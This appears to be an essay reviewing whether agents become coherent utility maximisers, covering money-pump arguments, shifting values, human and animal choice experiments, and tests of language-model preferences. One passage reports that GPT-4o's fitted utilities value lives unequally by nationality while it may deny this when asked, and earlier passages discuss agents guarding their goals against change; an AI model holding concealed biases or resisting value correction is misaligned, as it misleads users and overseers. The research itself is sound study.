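Suppose now that the agent loses 5 units whenever it changes a preference, because the change takes effort or might damage something else. The agent has one cycle in its preferences about drinks, another about hats and a third about paintings, and it loses 3 units each time it goes round a cycle. It expects to go round the drinks cycle ten more times, which would lose it 30 units, so it repairs that one. It expects to go round the hats cycle only once more, so it would lose less by leaving that one as it is. Nobody ever offers it a painting, so it never finds out about the third cycle. Its preferences stop changing after the one repair, with two cycles remaining.

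The agent might not even repair the drinks cycle if it had an easier way to stop the losses. A reply to Grace's question *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* suggests that an agent can contain an inconsistency by refusing to trade between the goods it values inconsistently and everything else, or by trading in one direction only. People seem to treat sacred values like this. Someone may have confused views about how much their family heirlooms are worth but lose nothing, because they never sell any.

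People who say that the environment makes agents coherent may therefore mean several things. They may mean that correction reduces an agent's losses, as repairing the drinks cycle did. They may mean that the agent's preferences eventually settle, which can happen while inconsistencies remain and might never happen if the method of repair is poor. Or they may mean that the preferences settle on a utility function the agent had all along. This much stronger claim is false of the agent with the cycle. Every ranking in the table contradicts one of that agent's original preferences, and its starting point and method of repair determined which one. Anyone who hopes to work out a machine's eventual goals from its present, inconsistent ones needs this stronger claim, or at least some knowledge of how the machine makes its repairs.

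### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

Grace asks whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would not mind swapping one apple for $2 and then the $2 for two apples, or doing the same in reverse. So it treats one apple as worth the same as two and, by repeating the steps, as worth the same as any number. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can put any value on anything can equally well conclude that it would be better off making its preferences more coherent or less coherent.

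The agent with cyclic preferences has a similar problem. When it compares them directly, it prefers A with 10 units of money to A with 7. But it went from the first to the second through three swaps, each of which it considered an improvement. The inconsistency alone doesn't settle whether the agent should trust the direct comparison, which implies that it has been wasting money, or its judgments about the swaps, which imply that it has done well and should carry on.

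One reply compares the agent to a market, where prices become more consistent because many people look for arbitrage (buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive). This explains how outsiders could put pressure on an agent, but it doesn't give the agent its own reason to become more consistent. The agent has such a reason only if it gives some comparisons priority, for instance by judging a series of trades by the overall result rather than by each step. People seem to do this. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good, and her impression is that they become more coherent over time. But she wanted an argument that would also apply to an alien mind, which might not prioritize comparisons in this way.

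The other routes work even if the agent has no reason to change. An agent that decides it doesn't mind losing money will still have less of it. If it needs money to keep running, richer rivals may displace it, and if its makers want the money, they will change the agent. Selection therefore favours coherence, but only where incoherence uses up something the agent needs or its makers want.

### Values that keep changing

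So far we have assumed that an agent wants the same things throughout, apart from occasional repairs to its preferences. The blogger nostalgebraist challenged this assumption in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). Much writing about AI assumes that an advanced system will have a single final goal, which governs everything else the system does and which nothing inside the system will ever change. nostalgebraist calls this structure a wrapper. Coherence arguments concern whether preferences are consistent, but an agent could have consistent preferences today and different, equally consistent ones next year.

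Humans don't have such a wrapper, and our goals often change without our objecting. Yet we are far more capable than other apes. nostalgebraist thinks our success comes from general skills, such as planning and understanding other people, which can serve many different goals. A person can plan a chess move to win a tournament prize, plan to spend the prize on renting a car, and plan to drive the car to buy milk, without having one goal that directs their whole life. An AI might be like this too, and might then be open to persuasion in a way that an agent with a fixed goal is not.

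Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, argues in an answer to nostalgebraist that unstable goals tend to become stable. He imagines a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so each has a reason to restrain or cure the other. If neither can win, they could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to repeatedly undoing each other's actions. Similarly, the earlier and later selves of an agent whose goals change over time can all agree that a stable goal would be good, though they will disagree about which.

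If Bensinger is right, correction leads the agent to one utility function that it did not start with. This could be the function of whichever self first became powerful enough to lock up the other. That self would then protect its goal because it would judge any change by its present values, which is also why Byrnes's honest agent would stay honest. But as nostalgebraist points out, this doesn't explain why an agent would have a fixed goal in the first place.

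The argument also works less well for people whose values change gradually than for werewolves. Alice's two selves undo each other's work every month, but someone who loved football at twenty and gardening at fifty has undone very little, and may be glad to have changed. At twenty, he could have spent a lot of effort making sure he never lost interest in football, but it is hard to see what he would have gained.

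Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in another answer that learning systems may need new values. Suppose someone with ordinary values, such as being kind and not stealing, has to choose between charities. Those values don't help much, so the person considers adopting utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. This would settle the choice, but it would also require things that their old values forbid. They might apply it only to charity, adjust it until it agrees with their old values in familiar cases, or reject it. Pope thinks that this is what we call moral philosophy, and that any system that can acquire values will probably do something like it. The person's old values influence which new ones they accept, but didn't already contain them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values,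 and that the results change with time and context.

Pope thinks that if the parts of a mind were intelligent enough, they should agree on a joint policy that leaves no gains unclaimed, and the mind would then act as though it had a utility function. He disagrees with Bensinger mainly about how fixed this function would be and how much of the mind's earlier variety it would preserve.

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod goes further in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), which defines a strongly coherent system as one that has final goals it can never change and whose decisions come close to maximising a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce systems that are, and proposes instead that values are context-dependent influences on decisions. Evolution selected animals for leaving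 descendants, but animals didn't acquire that as a goal. They acquired fear, playfulness, friendship and love, each of which helped in certain situations, and which they now value for their own sake. DragonGod offers this as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which environments make systems more coherent, and by how much.

A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests a middle position, in which values that depend on context can become more coherent by no longer interfering with each other. Agents will tend to resolve the inconsistencies they notice, at least among the things they care about most. But they won't turn themselves into utility maximisers in every respect, because that would mean giving up some of what they value now. DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse,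 since they too would judge the change by their present values. The argument that agents protect their goals therefore also implies that agents with a mixture of values will resist simplifying them.

Some defenders of coherent agents reply that an agent can refuse to become a utility maximiser and still build one. Humans might be an example. Animals have had no opportunity to become strongly coherent, these defenders argue, and the first species clever enough to do so would find it easier to build a coherent machine than to remake itself. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design such a machine for the real world, since we get capable systems through training, which produces contextual ones. The defenders think this is temporary, because one can always put a mind inside a program that compares plans and carries out the one that scores highest. They accept that this would be inefficient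 at first, but think a determined designer could improve it.

That reply may well be correct, but it makes the outcome depend on what somebody chooses to build, whereas the original argument was supposed to show that agents become coherent whatever their designers intended. Another commenter, on nostalgebraist's question, is suspicious of any argument that AI systems will behave in a certain way whatever data they learn from, because the data has mattered so much for every system so far. The commenter expects the pull towards a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the pull towards goals people deliberately specify.

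### What an agent gives up to be coherent

Even if an agent can become coherent and has a reason to, it may have better uses for its resources. This is Bales's main reason for rejecting the premise of avoidance, the claim that advanced AI will not be exploitable.

He argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it appears. For instance, if an AI's only inconsistent preferences concern a rare mineral, they are harmless until it meets someone who owns some. Immunity also offers little protection against exploitation in the everyday sense. Fraudsters use false information, employers use economic power, and investors use a better understanding of the stock market. All of these methods work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. An AI with limited effort to devote to self-improvement might lose less money by learning about finance than by searching for cycles in its preferences.

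Bales also points out a drawback when an incoherent AI designs a coherent successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives its successor a consistent ranking with A above C. The successor may pay to swap C for A. From the AI's own point of view, the successor has then paid to make things worse. Each of the three repairs has a similar drawback because it contradicts one of the AI's present preferences. The AI would have to weigh this drawback against the losses it expects from the cycle, and it might decide to leave the cycle in place.

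Institutions seem to have made this choice. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Bales infers that the cycles do little harm in practice or that voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. He therefore suggests a more limited version of the premise, that an AI comes close to maximising expected utility in the situations it is most likely to meet, and perhaps in most of its dealings with humans, but not everywhere.

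Maximizing a utility function also takes computation, sometimes more than an agent can do. Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) considers decisions with many parts, such as which of a hundred investments to make. If each investment is a yes-or-no choice, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30. An agent whose total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each investment can decide on each one separately, without comparing combinations. Camara calls this narrow choice bracketing.

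Other utility functions are much harder to maximise. Camara counts a way of choosing as tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the parts of a decision are interchangeable, as a pound from one investment is with a pound from another, and if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, then an agent can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility is the sum of a separate utility for each part. This rules out many utility functions. For example, an investor who cares only about total income would have to be indifferent to risk, because each extra pound would have to be worth the same however much the other investments paid.

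If the parts are not interchangeable, the utility function can include some connections between them, but not too many. For example, someone choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can work out what they would buy in each location and then choose the location. Camara proves that tractable agents who maximise expected utility must behave as if they broke up their decisions in roughly this way.

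An agent whose real goal has too many connections can face what Camara calls a choice trilemma. For many such goals, it can do any two of the following but not all three: choose tractably, satisfy the expected utility axioms, and guarantee itself some fixed fraction of the best possible result. If it gives up the axioms, it can use shortcuts, some of which involve choosing at random, to guarantee, say, half or two thirds of the best result. If it keeps the axioms and chooses tractably, it has to act as if it had a simpler goal, and the results may be arbitrarily bad when measured by its real goal.

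This is a serious problem for the idea that correction leads to coherence, because a training process that rewarded such an agent for achieving its goal would favour the shortcuts and so move it away from the axioms. But Camara's results are about guarantees that cover every problem of a certain kind, however large, so an agent that met only easy cases might never have to choose between coherence and success. People do seem to simplify. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, found that 73% of their subjects were best described as treating connected choices separately, and 14% as taking the connections fully into account.

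### One pressure among several

In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, Salamon suggests that there may be several simple mathematical accounts of how to be a mind, each of which reinforces itself in some circumstances, and that minds could develop towards any of them. One is the "VNM-agent", which has a fixed utility function and maximises it for ever. People who believe that it is rational to maximise utility will practise doing so and get better at it, and may build machines that are better still. People who took some other pattern as their model would get better at that one. She compares this to the way animals can find their way by sight, sonar or smell. Each of these works well enough to persist, and evolution has not replaced them all with the best one.

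She admits she doesn't know whether such alternatives exist for minds. To be convinced, she would want to see a different kind of mind that demonstrably keeps its own pattern going. Ngo also thinks people have taken the utility theorem too seriously, but he hopes to find one elegant theory to replace it, as Darwin's theory brought order to biology, rather than several equally good alternatives.

One commenter prefers to talk about pressures rather than kinds of agent. The risk of exploitation pushes a mind towards maximising expected utility, but other pressures act on it too. Its computing power is limited, and it may do better if others find it easy to cooperate with, which could favour keeping promises or following rules. Another commenter thinks the strongest pressures come from being part of something larger or being made of smaller parts. For example, a shopkeeper who never cheats customers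 will miss some chances of profit but may have more customers, and a town full of such shopkeepers may do better than its neighbours. We get a pure utility maximiser only if we assume that every pressure except exploitation is absent or too weak to matter.

Utility maximisation may also reinforce itself more strongly than other patterns. Another commenter on Salamon's essay points out that an agent that cares about results will try to preserve and improve its ability to get them, so it becomes more effective at pursuing them, and competition between agents adds to the effect. The commenter thinks this change might happen, but doesn't think it would be especially rational. But an agent that cares about results may get more of them by keeping its promises or by using Camara's shortcuts, and the same feedback would then strengthen those habits.

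## People and animals: how well a utility function fits, and what losses change

Economists have long tested whether people's choices fit a utility function. Since any behaviour fits some function, they define the outcomes in advance, usually as baskets of goods, and assume that people want more of each good. Several experimenters have also taken money from people whose choices were inconsistent, to see whether those people would change their choices.

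### A contradiction between two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk, and the prices change from one week to the next.

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a carton of milk | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 2 cartons | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 loaves, 1 carton | $5 | $4 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining dollar on more bread. They didn't, which revealed a strict preference for the basket they bought. In week 2 they revealed the opposite preference, so no utility function that increases with bread and milk fits both purchases. A shopper who bought the cheaper basket each week would pass the test, because the other basket would always have cost more than they spent.

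Economists extend this test to any number of purchases. A basket is revealed to be at least as good as another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly better if the other cost less. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of "at least as good" comparisons leads from one basket to another, the last basket can't also be revealed to be strictly better than the first. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, rely on the economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it obeys GARP. This function only has to rank baskets correctly and doesn't have to satisfy the axioms about risk, so a person can pass Afriat's test without maximising expected utility.

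*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) uses the prices and quantities in the table to show how a trader could profit from the shopper. The trader starts with one loaf and two cartons, sells them to the shopper for $5, and restocks with the other basket for $4. A week later the trader sells that basket to the shopper for $5 and buys back the original one for $4. The trader now has the original stock and $2 more. The shopper paid normal prices throughout and may never notice the loss, but could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $2 less.

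Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use this profit to measure how badly someone violates GARP. For a cycle of n purchases, with xₖ the basket bought at prices pₖ, their money pump index is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. The top line is the trader's profit, and the bottom line is what the shopper spent. In the example, the index is $2/$10, or 20%.

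A trader can sometimes make this kind of profit from a shopper who does have a utility function. Suppose someone buys one loaf at $1 in a week when they are short of money, and two loaves at $2 each after payday. They obey GARP, because two loaves in the first week would have cost more than they spent. But they paid $5 in total, and could have paid $4 by buying two loaves first and one later. Lanier and colleagues explain that such profits are impossible only if the purchases fit a utility function in which an extra dollar is always worth the same to the shopper. The index avoids this problem by counting only cycles that violate GARP.

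### How many people pass

Echenique and colleagues applied the test to two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 households, about 80%, violated GARP at least once. The typical violation was small, with the index averaging about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average $213 a month.

Even these violations may come from errors in the price data rather than inconsistent choices. The researchers used shelf prices, but some people paid less with coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors of that size, they couldn't rule out that every household was perfectly consistent. Their method tends to attribute violations to price errors, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large before about 5% of the violations were too big to explain this way.

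It is also hard to know what a good score would be. The researchers simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among the products at random, and on average only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. Real households did far worse. Since random shoppers aren't pursuing a goal, a person can pass Afriat's test without maximising anything, and the share of people who pass is a poor measure of how rational they are.

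The data also help show how hard it is to find one's own inconsistencies. Among 26 purchases there are 325 pairs to compare, but about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing the average index over all violations is impractical for large datasets. But comparing pairs caught 395 of the 396 inconsistent households, and searching cycles of three and four purchases caught the other one.

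Laboratory experiments can use stricter tests. Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each paying out in only one of three possible states. The subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other states. The choices of 20 people (13%) fitted some utility function exactly, but nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly.

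People in this experiment could have a utility function over portfolios and still violate expected utility. Suppose security 1 is the cheapest and security 3 the most expensive, and someone buys most of security 2 and least of security 3. If they thought state 1 was at least as likely as state 2, they could swap their holdings of the first two securities and get prospects at least as good for less money. So they must think state 1 is less likely than state 2, which has a probability of one third. Now suppose the prices of securities 1 and 3 are swapped, and the person swaps their holdings of them too. By the same reasoning, they must think state 3 has a probability below one third. But states 1 and 3 can't both have probabilities below one third, because the two must add up to two thirds. The two choices don't violate GARP, because neither portfolio was affordable when the person chose the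 other. The person may dislike relying on unknown probabilities.

An exact fit is a demanding test when someone makes many fine-grained choices, so Dembo and colleagues also calculated how far each budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Shrinking the budgets by less than 10% was enough to make the choices of 28.6% of the subjects fit expected utility, and those of 68.2% fit a broader class of utility functions that allows for a dislike of unknown probabilities.

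### Practice without losses

People may become more consistent just by repeating the same choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany fifteen menus, each with two to four lotteries drawn from a set of seven with money prizes. Each person saw every menu five times without feedback, making 75 decisions in all. They could also decline to choose, at a small expected cost.

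By the last round, 57.5% of the subjects chose as if they had a strict ranking of the lotteries, and 40% chose as if they were maximising expected utility. Both shares were nearly twice as high as in the first round, and people also decided faster. Across all 75 decisions, about a quarter of the subjects fitted a ranking and about a fifth fitted expected utility, if we allow them to be indifferent between some lotteries. Those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent.

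The option to decline matters because people may have preferential gaps. Someone might choose X over Y and Y over Z, but decline to choose between X and Z. Their preferences would be incomplete and intransitive, but would contain no cycle. If an experimenter forced them to choose, they might pick Z, and the forced choice would create a cycle in the data. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people were significantly more consistent when they were free not to choose. In their own experiment, people seldom declined, and did so mainly when the menus were difficult.

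Nobody in this experiment lost money by being inconsistent. So if people become more consistent after someone exploits them, we need to ask how much of the change would have happened anyway.

### Asking a higher price for the less preferred bet

Most experiments on exploitation use a contradiction that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. In a typical pair of bets, the safe bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The two bets have almost the same average payoff. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. When Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payoffs, 32% of responses showed this preference reversal, and only 5% showed the opposite one. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the research that followed.

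The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but confirmed it. When their subjects played for real money, 26% of choices showed the usual reversal and 8% showed the opposite.

A trader can exploit a preference reversal. If someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, the trader can sell them the long shot for $5, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet for $3. The person has lost $2 and has no bet.

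This looks like a cycle: the person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3, and values $3 as much as the safe bet. But the stated prices may not reflect what the person would choose. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 reversals, the sum fell between the two stated prices, so the choices could show what caused the reversal. Only 10% of these reversals involved intransitive choices. In about two thirds, the person chose the fixed sum over the long shot, although they had priced the long shot higher. One explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the low chance of winning.

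Some people do choose in cycles, however. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked 576 people to choose between options, without pricing them. One long shot paid £18 on tickets 1 to 30 out of 100, and the matching safer bet paid £8 on tickets 1 to 60. The third option in each set was a smaller sum for certain. In 13.9% of 1,856 sets of three choices, people preferred the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the certain sum, and the certain sum to the safer bet. Only 2.9% showed the opposite cycle, so random mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

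The researchers had predicted this direction from regret theory, in which people care how their prize compares with what the rejected option would have paid. Winning nothing feels different when the alternative would have paid £8 than when it would have paid £4. So an option's value depends on what the person compares it with, whereas money-pump arguments against cycles assume that it doesn't. In later experiments, people's choices formed fewer cycles when the display made it harder to compare the two options ticket by ticket.

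### Taking money from inconsistent people

Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted a half-hour interview in which Lichtenstein took a student through a money pump. The student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 401. He saw at once that he was losing points. Lichtenstein said he could fix this by lowering his price for the long shot to 399, and he replied that this would be "just to make myself look rational". He didn't think 399 was what the bet was worth to him, and he still preferred the safe bet. He said he might change something, but would need more time to think.

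In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) took real money from people who showed preference reversals. As Braga describes the experiment, people chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and then repeated both tasks. Between the two runs, the experimenters put some of them through one round of trades for every pair in which their prices had contradicted their choice. These people knew that the experimenters could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that the trades would form a money pump.

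| | Average reversals, first run | Average reversals, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Trades after each run | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

One round of losses cut the number of reversals in the exploited group by about a third, compared with a ninth in the other group. But the exploited group had started with more reversals, and the two groups ended with almost the same number. The average gap between the prices of the two bets fell by about the same dollar amount in both groups. The second run used the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people learned anything they could use elsewhere.

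Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the losses more immediate. They presented one pair of bets at a time to 83 people, exploited any reversal on the spot, and repeated the pair until the person's prices agreed with their choice. According to Braga, 29 people reversed on the first pair and stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Of those 29, only five reversed on the second pair and none on the third. So the lesson carried over to new bets, though these were of the same kind and the same trader could still exploit any reversal.

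People can also carry the lesson over to settings where no trader exploits them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, exposed people to such losses in one setting and found that they became more consistent in another, where the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and colleagues report that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated, while their preferences between the bets stayed the same. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, people learned the same lesson from made-up examples of money pumps, without losing anything themselves.

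People facing these bets can stop their losses by raising the price of the safe bet, lowering the price of the long shot, or changing their choice. They mostly lower the price of the long shot, so their repairs are much easier to predict than those of the agent that could repair its cycle in three ways. This makes sense if most reversals come from overpricing, because people are then correcting a mistaken price to match a preference they already had. But lowering a price is also an easy way to stop the losses, and the student's answers suggest that someone might do it without believing the new price is right. Cherry and Shogren found that their subjects also put lower values on other unlikely prizes afterwards, so some people may have learned a general rule about pricing long shots.

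How much people correct their mistakes also depends on what those mistakes cost them. Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment, which had no money pump, cost people an average of only 0.64 cents per decision. Braga objects that this figure is probably too low, because we can't observe what each bet was worth to them. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus random errors fitted as well as any model could. If some reversals are random errors, a trader can't count on the same person repeating them.

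### Markets that don't exploit anyone

Ordinary buyers and sellers rarely meet a trader who leads them through a cycle of trades that leaves them with what they started with, but less money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that this happens mostly in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. The researchers wanted to know whether normal trading also makes people's preferences consistent.

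In one experiment, 175 students traded two bets in groups of five or seven. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safe bet gave an 81% chance of £4. Students bought and sold each bet in separate auctions, each repeated six times, and learned the market price after every round. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
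| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals didn't fall in either kind of auction, but the same students' buying and selling prices for the long shot became more consistent. At first, they asked an average of £1.46 more to sell it than they would pay to buy it. By round 6 the gap was 53 pence, and it was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose bids set the market price.

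The difference may lie in what people can learn from an auction. Suppose a student would be happy to sell a bet for £3 but asks for £5. If the price turns out to be £4, they miss a profitable sale and have a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £2 or £6, they lose nothing by their mistake. Students therefore lose money from only some mistakes about a bet's value, and they never have to compare that value with their choice between the two bets. Someone who starts from the prize when setting a price can keep doing so even when they understand the auction perfectly.

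An earlier experiment by James Cox and Grether found that reversals became rarer over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that the type of auction was partly responsible. In a second-price selling auction, the seller who asks the least is paid the second-lowest asking price. Most sellers therefore see a market price below their own. If they lower their prices towards it, the price of the long shot falls furthest, because people are least sure what it is worth. Reversals then become rarer even though nobody has learned what the bet is worth to them. To avoid this effect, Loomes and colleagues set the price in their own auctions at the middle bid.

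So which inconsistencies people correct depends on which ones cost them money in a particular environment. The trader in Chu and Chu's experiment took money from people whose prices contradicted their choices, and the contradictions soon disappeared. In the auctions, people lost money mainly by asking too much or bidding too little, and those were the errors they corrected.

### Animals whose preferences seem to reverse

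Animals can't say what price they would accept, so experimenters rely on their choices. In an eleven-month experiment described in *Preference Reversal* (1981), birds chose by pecking between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. When the smaller reward was almost immediate and the larger one took four seconds, every bird preferred the smaller. As the experimenters delayed both rewards further, every bird switched to the larger one. The group that averaged a patient member's valuations with an impatient member's reversed its preference in much the same way.

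This doesn't violate transitivity, because a small reward now and a small reward later are different outcomes. A utility function that assigns a value to each combination of size and delay can fit all the birds' choices. The birds' preferences may still change as a reward gets closer, in which case a bird that could commit in advance would choose differently from one that couldn't.

Grey jays come closer to a true cycle. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite reported an experiment in which jays could take one raisin from a short way into a tube, two from further in, or three from further still. Going deeper into a tube presumably feels more dangerous to a bird. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three. Like the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single lump of sugar, they may have ignored a small difference in one respect but noticed a larger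 one.

In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer offered another explanation for such results. They showed with a mathematical model that an animal can maximise its fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and reproducing, and still appear to have intransitive preferences. The best choice for an animal depends on its state, such as how much energy it has stored, so an observer who ignores that state may wrongly conclude that the animal's choices are inconsistent.

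Suppose a bird can get a small meal in a safe place (A), a medium meal in a riskier place (B), or a large meal in a dangerous place (C). When it is well fed, it avoids danger, so it chooses A over B and B over C. When it is close to starving, it chooses C over A. An observer who recorded only these choices would find a cycle, but one who also recorded the bird's energy reserves could fit a single utility function to all three.

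To tell whether a violation is an error, we can ask what would happen to the agent if it became consistent over the options as we have described them. The student with the two bets would stop losing points. But if the bird always chose the safest place, it would starve when its reserves ran low, and if it always chose the largest meal, it would face predators when it didn't need the food.

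## How coherent and how exploitable language models are

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is and picking one. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, reword the options or swap their order, and start a new conversation each time so that the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Most of the tests below compare answers from separate conversations, so they treat all of a model's answers as the choices of one agent.

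### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked only about those they expected to learn most from.

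They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), as though the model drew a new utility for it from a bell curve whenever someone asked. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one Φ(1), or 84%, of the time.

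The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

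The fitted functions also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the researchers note that it may deny favouring any country when asked directly. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent as the models grow.

This method can't show whether a model's preferences are complete. The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. If it always picks the first option, swapping the order makes it choose each outcome half the time, which looks like indifference. To tell a gap from indifference, the researchers would have to improve one of the options slightly and ask again.

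### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something close to this. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one feature. They call each set of seven a ladder. In one example from their laboratory's presentation of the work (MINT, *Incoherent Values?*), the lowest step is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. In the middle the person is happy, and at the top they are happier than they have ever been.

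The researchers discarded ladders whose order was doubtful and kept 100. They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Suppose one alternative is saving an alligator's life. As the happiness becomes more intense, a coherent model should choose it over the alligator more often, or at least no less often. Each combination of ladder and alternative gives a seven-point curve, and the main score is the share of curves that never fall.

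When models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they put them in the right order about 97% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of the curves never fell. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, became less likely to choose happiness over the alligator when mild happiness became ordinary happiness, and again at the top of the ladder.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
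|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | |

"With reasoning" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers. This helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot and Claude and Nemotron a little, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Size did not have a consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

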